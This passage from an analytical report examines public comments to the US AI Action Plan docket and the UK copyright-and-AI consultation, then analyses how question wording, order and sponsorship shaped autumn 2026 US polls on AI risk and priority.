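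They also described 463 less detailed comments that fit only one worldview. The commenters often called it theft for AI to use copyrighted work, then raised job losses, the devaluing of creative work, environmental damage and national security. Some wanted a halt to AI development. Copyright seems to have been the most familiar of their several complaints about AI.

The 95 percent figure therefore measures how often a subject came up, and it probably overstates how many people were worried about copyright and nothing else. The distinction matters for policy because licensing fees might help an illustrator who has lost income but would do nothing for someone whose main objection is the electricity that data centers use.

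Comments on the same subject can also take different positions. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor, asks the government to affirm that training AI on copyrighted works can be fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's permission. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that describes its purpose as the responsible development of AI tools, also wrote about copyright and stressed how existing law fosters innovation. A count of comments "on copyright" groups both with Szymczak. Few of the individuals who commented are likely to have agreed with Sag, given the negative tone of their comments.

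### Why so many people wrote about it

Abdullahi reports in *Paul McCartney Gives 400 Creatives' Voices Wings* that four hundred entertainment figures, including McCartney, signed a letter, and that its organizers submitted it to the docket and kept gathering support after the deadline. A statement from members of the industry also appeared as a petition, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*. But signing a letter does not add a separate copy of it to the docket, and neither text is known to have served as a template for individual comments.

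The published file is poorly suited to finding template comments because NITRD removed "duplicative" submissions before posting it, without specifying whether that meant two comments from one person or the same text from many people. Campaigns can also work without a script. When the White House later requested comments on AI again, The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* urged musicians and other artists to write from their own experience. Software that searches for copied text would not detect a campaign behind comments produced that way.

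Joint letters skew the counts in the opposite direction. Copyright Alliance's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) came from a group that says it represents over two million creators. RIAA (2025), the record companies' association, filed another submission with nine music, performer and labor groups, including SAG-AFTRA. Each counted as one comment, the same as a one-sentence anonymous comment.

The concern also predated the request. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Imbue analyzed the comments from the roughly 1,200 individuals who replied. Intellectual property and personal economic losses were far more prominent concerns than discrimination, deepfakes and giving AI systems the right values. Three-quarters of the commenters wanted regulation. About two-thirds described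 harm to some group, but only 9 percent described harm to themselves, and Imbue concluded that their pessimism came more from fear than from experience. That conclusion may go too far, because people can have good evidence about what is happening to their colleagues.

Twenty-one percent of those commenters called themselves artists, compared with 1.6 percent of the American workforce. If both figures are right, artists were about 16 times as likely to comment as everyone else:

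(0.21 / 0.79) / (0.016 / 0.984) ≈ 16

The true ratio is probably lower, because many people who call themselves artists earn their living in other ways and don't appear in the workforce figure. Even so, this is one of the few AI dockets where anyone can roughly measure self-selection.

But artists' turnout can't explain the whole ranking. They made up a fifth of the commenters, and Imbue found that their concerns were mostly the same as everyone else's, though they worried much more about their own incomes. Imbue also pointed out that the Commerce Department is a natural place to send complaints about income and property.

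Copyright's share in 2025 implies an even larger difference in turnout. If half of all Americans were worried about AI and copyright, they would have to be 19 times as likely to comment as the other half to write 95 percent of the individual comments. If only a fifth were worried, they would have to be 76 times as likely to comment as everyone else. Either a campaign or ordinary self-selection could produce a gap like that. The comments contain no evidence that commenters had misjudged the danger.

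### How unusual the docket was

Individuals in ordinary federal rulemaking raise a much wider mix of concerns. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026. They grouped near-identical comments to limit the effect of mass campaigns, then used a language model to pick out claims and assign each a main concern. For individuals, 35 percent of claims were about the environment, 20 percent about public health, 12 percent about equity and justice, and 7 percent about costs and jobs. Individuals had the most varied concerns of any group. Among companies, 63 percent of claims were about economic costs and benefits, and among law firms, 67 percent were about legal authority.

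Comparing 95 percent with the leading concern of 35 percent in the DOCKET figures exaggerates the difference, because those figures combine thousands of proceedings on different subjects. If everyone who commented on a clean-air rule wrote about pollution, and everyone who commented on a hospital rule wrote about health, one concern would dominate each docket, but the combined figures would still look varied. Spangher and colleagues scored how differently pairs of groups framed their concerns, with zero meaning no difference. The average was 0.18 for groups commenting in the same docket and 0.42 for comparisons across dockets, so a good deal of the variety comes from the subject of the proceeding.

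Their categories are also broader than IFP's. A complaint about training on artists' work could count as an economic, legal or fairness concern. Because IFP did not group similar comments, a campaign would have had more effect on its totals.

On the other hand, the White House had asked about all of AI policy, from export controls to schools, so it could reasonably have expected more varied comments than an agency gets on a proposed rule about a single pollutant. Comments that come mostly from individuals do not have to focus on one topic. Individuals were 83 percent of respondents to Canada's recent consultation on AI, and a keyword count in BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found a divided public.

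### What became of the comments

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP compared it with the comments from 755 organizations and found that it left out three of their common priorities: guidance on AI and copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. AGORA's summary of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also lists no measure on copyright, though it lists safeguards against deepfakes. In his speech introducing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not be so strict that it holds back innovation.

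Organizations had more success on other subjects. Many had asked for AI education, investment in data centers and the power grid, and cooperation between government and industry, all of which are in the plan. Karakanta and colleagues similarly found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

Critics saw this as capture by the industry. More than 90 groups had published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before, and the leaders of the AI Now Institute, which helped organize it, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official one. But the official plan could have resembled companies' comments without being shaped by them. The administration had announced its aim of AI dominance before it asked for comments, and companies had obvious reasons to endorse that aim. Some of the plan's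 prominent items, such as its campaign against "woke AI", had also interested only a few of the organizations that commented.

The influence of comments is easier to trace in binding rulemaking than in the Action Plan request, which gave commenters no draft to correct. Spangher and colleagues found that when agencies changed a provision of a proposed rule, they took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments they had linked to that provision. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26 percent.

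Even in binding rulemaking, commenters often fail to get what they ask for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale studies that found at best weak links between commenters' requests and final rules. It also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Most individuals' comments on the Action Plan had neither.

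Tran and her colleagues excluded such comments from their research. Of the 13,698 comments they collected from 40 federal proceedings on AI, they dropped 10,452 for being too short, including 8,327 from individuals. They also removed mass-campaign comments. This made sense for a study of the evidence that commenters cite. But officials who applied the same filter to the Action Plan docket would have discarded most of what it contained about copyright unread, which is one reason that rules for handling mass comments matter.

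No public record shows how OSTP's staff weighed the comments. The plan did not mention copyright, which was not a complete victory for AI companies, since Sag and others had wanted it to affirm fair use. Szymczak had asked the government not to create new exemptions, and the plan created none, though as an advisory document it had no power to. Thousands of angry comments may have persuaded officials to leave copyright out, or officials may have wanted to avoid a legal fight regardless of the comments. The British government changed course after its own consultation on copyright, but in the US, at least 88 percent of the comments were about copyright and they had no visible effect on the plan.

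## The UK consultation on copyright and AI

On December 17, 2024, seven weeks before the White House asked for priorities, the British government asked how copyright law should treat the use of people's work to train AI. This question was much narrower than the White House's, and the government, unlike the White House, listed possible answers and said which one it preferred. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ran until February 25, 2025, invited replies from "anyone with an interest in these issues", so respondents again selected themselves. About 11,500 replied, or one for every 6,000 UK residents, a much higher rate than in the American docket.

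### The four options

Copying a protected work in Britain generally requires a licence. The law makes an exception for data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. The government's preferred option would have let AI developers copy any work they could lawfully access, unless its owner had opted out in a form that software could read. European Union law has a similar exception.

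| Option | What it would do | Share of online responses | Share with emails counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Require licences in all cases, with supporting measures such as transparency | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | "very low" |
| 3 | Allow data mining unless the owner opts out, with transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

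The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the online figures, which cover 10,112 responses, 1.5 percent of them with no preference. Three months later, the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences officials could find in about 1,400 emails. By then, newspapers had reported the 88 percent figure.

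If the revised figures are shares of all 11,520 responses, then roughly three in ten emails backed option 1 and about as many backed leaving the law unchanged, which is quite different from the online replies.

Options 0 and 1 were also closer than the gap between 88 and 7 percent suggests. The UK government found that many supporters of option 1 were content with copyright law itself but wanted help enforcing it. Most of all, they wanted developers to disclose what they had trained their models on, since an illustrator can't charge for a use she doesn't know about. Option 0 offered no such help, so people who liked the current law but wanted disclosure had to choose option 1, which was a package, like the actors' contract.

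It is therefore safer to conclude that 95 percent of online respondents chose one of the two options without a new exception. It would be wrong to conclude that nearly nine in ten respondents wanted stricter copyright law. On a separate question, over 90 percent said developers should disclose their sources.

### How officials read the responses

After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 of its policy officials and analysts to the task, or around 144 responses each. For each question, they recorded the themes a response raised and whether it was broadly positive or negative. They also noted more complicated views, such as support for a particular type of licensing. They checked one another's work for consistency.

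This showed which views people tended to hold together, including combinations the government had not asked about. For example, people who supported licensing often supported transparency too.

Human readers make mistakes too, and the UK government did not publish how often two officials coded the same response the same way. The readers worked for one of the bodies that had written the consultation, so they had expertise but were not independent. Neither problem could have affected the 88 percent figure, because online respondents picked their preferred option from a list. Coding mattered for the written answers and for the emails, where officials sometimes had to work out which option the writer supported.

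### What produced the 88 percent

Over 3,000 responses, which the government called "just under a third", used template letters or template survey answers that interested organizations had distributed. One can test how much the templates mattered by assuming that all of them came through the online survey and backed option 1:

0.88 × 10,112 ≈ 8,899 responses for option 1

(8,899 − 3,000) / (10,112 − 3,000) ≈ 83 percent

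Removing the templates would lower Option 1's 88 percent share by less if any of them arrived by email or backed another option. If "just under a third" meant as many as 3,800 responses, Option 1 would still have 81 percent of the remaining responses. It would lose its majority only if more than 7,600 of its online responses were templates.

This calculation removes copied text but not the effects of campaigning. The National Law Review described a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders, and many of their supporters presumably wrote their own answers. In the consultation's last month, 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. According to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), the 12 track titles together read "The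 British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies".

The album made a technical change to copyright law easy to picture, but it gave people no new evidence about how likely musicians were to lose their income. Nobody knows how many people responded to the consultation because of the album.

The result probably owes more to who responded than to the templates. The UK government wrote that the distribution "partly reflects the large response" from individual creators and the creative industries. Most technology respondents, including AI developers, preferred one of the two new exceptions.

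The government's December statement did not give the number of respondents from each sector, but its figures imply a rough upper limit on the number from technology. Options 2 and 3 together received about 354 online responses. If most technology respondents chose one of these options, at most about 700 responded online, or 7 percent of the total. The actual number was probably lower, since some of the 354 responses came from researchers and others outside the industry.

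Creators and technology companies gave nearly opposite answers, so the total depended heavily on how many of each replied.

### What the wider public thought

Some journalists treated the result as a poll. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported in its headline that just 3 percent of the public agreed with the government. MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* said ministers had been "advised by the public" to tighten the rules.

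Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of British adults about the four options. The closest poll favorable to creators is a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults, described in InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. In that survey, 67 percent said companies should have to pay for the content they had used, and 9 percent said they should not. Among people who took a side, 88 percent favored payment, the same share that option 1 received online.

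The match is partly coincidence, because paying for work is different from needing permission to use it. A few respondents to the consultation proposed a statutory licence or levy, under which developers would have to pay but could use any lawfully available work without permission. Someone who wanted that system would count among the 67 percent but disagree with option 1. The survey's sponsor, a publisher, also had an interest in licensing.

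A technology trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), commissioned a poll that seems to point the other way. According to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), support for letting AI models learn from publicly available online content exceeded opposition by 14 percentage points. The examples of such content included blogs, forums and news articles, which are less likely than a song or a novel to make people think of an artist losing their livelihood.

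The two polls are compatible. People can think both that AI should be allowed to learn from public websites and that its makers should pay, and each sponsor asked about the view that suited it. Together, the polls make it likely that the public shared the creators' wish for payment, but they don't make it likely that nearly nine in ten adults would have required a licence in every case.

The trade body's poll also found that AI users and non-users disagreed sharply. Support led by 37 points among AI users, who were 68 percent of voters. Since the overall lead was only 14 points, opponents must have led by about 35 points among everyone else. Using AI may make people more relaxed about how developers train it, or people who dislike the training may avoid the products. Either way, if few ordinary users respond to a consultation, the responses will probably show more opposition than there is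 in the population.

### What the government did

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating a data bill, and members tried to amend it to protect copyright. The Commons and the Lords sent the bill back and forth over these amendments, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. They settled on a compromise that required the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by March 18, 2026.

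On that day, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government no longer had a preferred option. "We have listened," she said in a statement quoted in Press Gazette's *UK government backs down on plan to water down copyright*. In its report, the government said it dropped the opt-out because of the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws.

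Creators objected that opting out would be so hard that few could manage it. Several developers of large models also objected that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would have little effect. The system did not yet exist, and the government concluded that it couldn't tell which prediction was right.

The government turned down the broad exception because of creators' concerns and uncertainty about foreign law. It did not adopt the option with the most support either, because it feared that if models trained abroad had to comply with British copyright rules, some developers would delay their products in Britain or withdraw them. The existing law therefore stayed in place. This was formally option 0, but the government described it as taking time to gather evidence, not as choosing that option. It also said it would look at a narrower exception for purposes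 such as scientific research.

The economic evidence was thin. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and recommended none of the options.

The government did side with most respondents on a less prominent question in the same consultation. Since 1988, British law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author. Most people who answered the question about this protection wanted to end it, and the government proposed to do so, citing a lack of evidence that it was still valuable.

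Progress since then has been slow. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition that gained over 10,000 signatures, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August 2026 that it needed to do more work before deciding. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, complained in a letter (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) that ministers had not yet said what regulatory action they would take. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

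Creators had blocked a change they opposed, but the campaign and the votes in Parliament also put pressure on ministers, so the consultation's separate effect is impossible to measure.

### Fear or a clear interest

Much of what creators wrote was about incentives. Many individuals used a template to argue that the opt-out "would disproportionately harm small creators", because they were the least likely to use it and the most exposed to competition from AI. An illustrator whose pictures appear on dozens of websites she doesn't control has good reason to doubt that she could opt them all out. The UK government treated this harm as one of two plausible outcomes and accepted that small rights holders would be hit hardest if opting out were legally or technically difficult.

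They also stood to lose income from an existing market for licences, because a developer that can legally copy a book for free has less reason to pay for it. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the consultation that 39 percent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions to do so.

Creators were less certain about what had already happened to their own work. The UK government cited a musicians' report in which 99 percent of the creators surveyed said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. It also cited a survey by an artists' collecting society in which only 22 percent had identified such a use and 63 percent were unsure. The surveys covered different people, so both may be accurate, but many creators evidently can't check because developers rarely disclose enough information.

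The best argument that the response was exaggerated is that British law has limited control over AI training. The UK government knew of no frontier models being trained in British data centers. Developers mostly train large models in countries such as the United States, where they argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said developers would train on British data whatever Britain decided about opt-outs. If so, the album's slogan overstated what ministers could legalize, and defeating the proposal protected musicians less than they may have hoped.

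British companies, however, often adapt existing models using smaller, specialized collections of data. This work is harder for them to move abroad, so creators had more to lose from an exception that covered it. The possibility of training abroad also weakens the developers' case, because if a British exception made little difference to musicians, it might not have attracted much investment either.

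Some respondents strongly opposed AI in general, and some were surely frightened. But the main objection would make sense to a calm person whose income depended on licences, so the 88 percent is better explained by affected people protecting their interests than by a mistake about risk. Their stake is a reason to give their evidence weight, but it doesn't make them representative of the country.

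### Who was hardly heard

Part of the burden of strict licensing would fall on people with little reason to answer a copyright consultation. By January 2026, 25 percent of British firms had adopted some form of AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier. An accountancy practice that uses an AI assistant might lose a product, or wait longer for a new one, if developers found the British market too expensive. Each firm's loss could be small and hard to foresee, while an illustrator might believe her whole business is at stake.

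Some users did respond, including the BioIndustry Association, which described its members' difficulty in getting data for use with AI. But the UK government acknowledged that the users who replied, including researchers and cultural heritage organizations, "may not reflect the full variety of sectors" that use AI.

Officials partly made up for this by considering those users' interests themselves. They cited the possible loss of AI tools across the economy as a reason not to adopt option 1, although few respondents had raised it. They also planned to use a survey of AI adoption to learn how copyright affects businesses outside the creative and technology sectors.

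## US opinion polls on AI in autumn 2026

Opinion polls mostly avoid the self-selection that filled the American and British dockets with creators. In several polls in September 2026, large majorities of Americans expressed worry about AI. Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for that autumn, only 1 percent of people named anything to do with computers or technology as the country's biggest problem.

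These results don't contradict each other, because the pollsters asked for different things.

### What three polls asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, covers a national sample of adults. Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a combined 73 percent that Quinnipiac reported in its headline. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Eighty-six percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

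AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and most of the rest were content with the pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

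AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The third poll, by The Economist/YouGov (2026), surveyed 1,401 registered voters from September 18 to 21. Fifty-three percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

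### The news that month

All three polls followed a few weeks of alarming news about AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Quinnipiac began its release by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". By October 8, when AP-NORC published its results, President Trump had pushed back against a slowdown and data centers had become a prominent issue in several midterm races.

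Much of the worry predated this news. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In January, 59 percent said the same in a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34 percent said it would do more good. Those figures had hardly changed since March.

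The "too fast" figures of 59, 71 and 64 percent come from three pollsters with different samples and methods, and polls on nearly the same question often differ by that much, so the figures do not show that concern rose and then fell. The polls also do not show how many of the 73 percent would have been less concerned about human survival a month earlier. Only an experiment that gives a warning to some people and withholds it from others could isolate the warning's effect.

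### Concern about a named threat

People answering a closed question about one threat don't have to think of the threat themselves, weigh it against anything else, or judge how likely it is. Quinnipiac's wording makes likelihood especially easy to ignore, because the question is about future systems that "could potentially" be a threat. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two and someone who puts it at one in a thousand can both truthfully answer "very concerned".

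The 73 percent figure therefore measures how many people agree that the threat is worrying, but not how it ranks among their worries or how often they think about it unprompted.

A September Politico poll, which Landymore describes, came closer to measuring beliefs about probability. About two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22 percent said the risk was very small or zero. These answers make it hard to dismiss the 73 percent as people politely agreeing with a frightening question. But "moderate" might mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another, and being almost certain that something *could* happen is different from expecting it.

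An earlier generation of pollsters faced the same difficulty with nuclear war. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) compared what people said about it in response to open and closed questions. Because nuclear war is so terrible, a closed question about it will almost always find a great deal of concern. An open question about the country's problems requires respondents to bring it up themselves, and someone who sincerely dreads nuclear war may still answer "unemployment" after spending the week looking for a job.

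People can also hold several such fears at once. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Many of Quinnipiac's 73 percent must also be concerned about one of these, perhaps more than about AI.

### Where AI ranks among the country's problems

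Gallup asks an open question, worded in its July topline as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). It sorts the answers into categories, none of which is specifically for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", had 1 percent, compared with 26 percent for government, the top category, and 17 percent for inflation.

In Pew Research Center's July poll, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), registered voters named in their own words the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. AI was not among the answers that reached 4 percent. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16.

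| Poll, 2026 | How people answered | Share for AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, autumn | One problem, in their own words | 1% (all computer and technology answers) | Government, 26% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue for candidates, in their own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Puck, July | One issue from a list | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Puck, July | First or second choice from the list | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |

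Puck's result is the most informative because voters can't simply have forgotten to mention AI. The pollster gave every voter a list of issues that included "artificial intelligence" and shuffled the order so that none benefited from coming first. Only 2 percent picked AI. The poll's stated margin of error is 3.6 points, but that applies to results near 50 percent. For a 2 percent answer the margin is about one point, so sampling error can't explain why so few voters put AI first.

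Both July polls were taken before September's warnings, but later rankings show no sign that AI rose to the top. In YouGov's survey of October 2 to 5, inflation reached a new high as Americans' most important issue (*Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue*, 2026). At the end of October, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

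Rankings have their own bias, which can make AI look less important than it is. If every voter put AI third, behind prices and corruption, it would score zero in Puck's poll, even on the combined measure. Gallup asks about problems "facing this country today", so someone who fears human extinction might reasonably not mention it, because it would be a future problem for the whole species. Someone who answers "jobs" because she expects software to take hers will probably be counted in an economic category, and the results won't show that she was thinking of AI.

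Even with these caveats, the gap between 73 percent and 1 or 2 percent is very large, which suggests that concern about AI is broad but a low priority for most people. A legislator could fairly infer from Quinnipiac's 86 percent that a law on safety standards would meet little public resistance. The figure is weaker evidence that many voters would change their vote over such a law.

In the spring, senior congressional staff predicted for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent included the cost of living, and 6 percent included AI and data centers. Fifty-one percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

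### Options, agreement and lists

The answer options in a poll can change its result more than several months of news can. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Some people who would accept a pause evidently prefer a slowdown when it is offered, although the two polls also worded the stricter option differently. A poll that CBS News published on September 18 similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

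An advocate of a pause could accurately quote the 48 percent, an opponent the 30 percent, and a supporter of some restraint 77 percent, the sum of Quinnipiac's two figures.

Merging categories has a similar effect. Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 percent if only the "very concerned" count. Merging can also hide political divisions. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, a gap of 10 points. In the Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on whether the risks were "very serious". The gaps differ partly because the second question was about AI's risks in general instead of extinction, but milder thresholds also tend to include more people from both parties.

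Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement or proposal whatever it contains, is another reason to be careful with the 86 percent. One test for it is to look at questions that ask people to choose between two positive options instead of saying yes or no. In a Quinnipiac question of this kind, 81 percent said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent said the reverse (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). In a Fox News poll the previous December, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

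Support for caution therefore remains strong even without agreement bias. These questions have a different weakness, because respondents can favor caution while giving up very little, and few people want to oppose safety or care. Quinnipiac did better by mentioning that standards might slow development, but it didn't specify whether the delay would last a month or a decade, or what respondents would have to do without in the meantime.

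It is easiest to mistake agreement for priority when a poll lists harms. In February 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked how concerned people were about a series of possible uses of AI, and majorities were "very concerned" about every one (*Flash Survey*, 2026). Respondents can give every item the top rating without deciding which matters most. A reader can then pick any item and truthfully report that most Americans are very concerned about it.

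AP-NORC's list worked better because it included things people might want from AI as well as things they might fear. About half of adults gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents weren't rating everything as highly important. But about 8 in 10 gave high importance to human control, and about as many to protecting workers, so the list couldn't show which of the two people considered more important. A question that made them choose would have shown this.

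### Question order

An earlier question can affect answers to a later one by bringing a subject to mind. In the Economist/YouGov survey from early October, the question on whether AI was advancing too quickly came directly after a set on the death penalty (The Economist/YouGov (2026)). In the late November survey, the same topic followed questions about an air traffic control outage, whether a cyberattack had caused it, a series of other technology outages, and how much respondents worried about cyberattacks (The Economist/YouGov (2026)).

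If more people had said "too quickly" in November, the cause might have been alarm at the outages themselves or just the pollster's reminder of them. The surveys also sampled different groups, registered voters in October and all citizens in November. To measure the effect of question order, a pollster would have to randomly give half of one sample the AI question first.

The order of questions in the September survey may have widened the gap between the parties on AI. The survey's tables list confidence in Trump's handling of AI eighth, right after his approval ratings on immigration, the military, foreign policy and tariffs. If the interviews followed that order, respondents had connected AI with the president before they got to other questions about it.

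Question order matters most for open questions, which are meant to pick up what is already on people's minds. In the October survey, the open question about the most important issue came third, well before any mention of AI. In Puck's poll, respondents chose issues in questions 2 and 3, and the main block on AI started at question 42. If either pollster had asked about AI first, AI's share would probably have been higher, but it would have been a worse measure of what people already had in mind.

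### Who paid for the poll

Morning Consult did its February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Its memo had the subject line "Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance". In the poll, 79 percent thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That figure is probably accurate, but "demands" is a strong word for agreement with a principle that few people would reject when the question mentions no military disadvantage.

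Sponsors can affect a poll through the questions they ask and the answers they publicize, even without biasing the sample or the arithmetic. Polls disagree, for example, about whether people think AI is good or bad on balance. In *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, 42 percent of voters thought AI would be more helpful and 39 percent thought it would be more harmful. Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good by a 19-point margin.

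The difference more likely comes from the questions than from the sympathies evident in the think tank's name. Puck is a news outlet, and its poll also found likely voters evenly split, at 38 to 39 percent, over whether AI would be helpful or harmful for humanity. Quinnipiac asked instead about people's day-to-day lives, where many may see little benefit so far. A sponsor who knew this could get the preferred answer by choosing between two fair questions.

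### Which threat worries people most

When people rate AI threats one at a time, several draw majorities of similar size, and extinction and rogue machines don't stand well above the rest. One would expect them to if vivid threats dominated public opinion the way copyright dominated the AI Action Plan docket. Seventy-three percent were concerned about human survival, about 80 percent wanted a high priority on human control and on workers, and 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025 (Gallup (2026)). The earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found in March that seven in 10 expected AI to cut jobs.

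In the few questions that asked people to compare two threats, loss of control came second. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about human misuse of AI than about loss of control, by 19 points. Voters polled for the Foundation for American Innovation leaned toward economic disruption over AI escaping human control when asked which worried them more.

Quinnipiac's wording for misuse, "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", could cover anything from fraud to an engineered plague. Some of the 52 percent may have had in mind a catastrophe caused by people. The result is good evidence that people fear other people more than they fear autonomous machines, but weaker evidence that they fear everyday harms more than disasters.

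The top concern also depends on which threats the pollster includes. In another poll described by RealClearPolling, the top concern was higher electricity costs, at 29 percent, followed by blackouts at 24 percent and job losses at 21 percent. Quinnipiac's choice between misuse and autonomous agents included none of these. In the other poll, people worried about the power grid were split between two answers about electricity, while those worried about work had one obvious choice.

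People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs nationally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete. That was up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 79 percent who expected fewer jobs nationally. The two results are consistent, because if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who predicted a reduction would be right and most workers would still keep their jobs.

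Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was one of the people the Associated Press interviewed for its story on the AP-NORC poll. His main concern was job losses, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That lack of control is part of what Slovic meant by dread. A pollster who asked Theusch only about human survival might well have recorded him as concerned without learning that he worried most about jobs.

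## Experiments on whether doomsday warnings displace other worries

In the September 2026 polls, Americans worried about extinction, jobs and misuse all at once, but a single poll can't show whether one worry has reduced another. Many critics of AI companies say that talk of human extinction crowds out other concerns by taking attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

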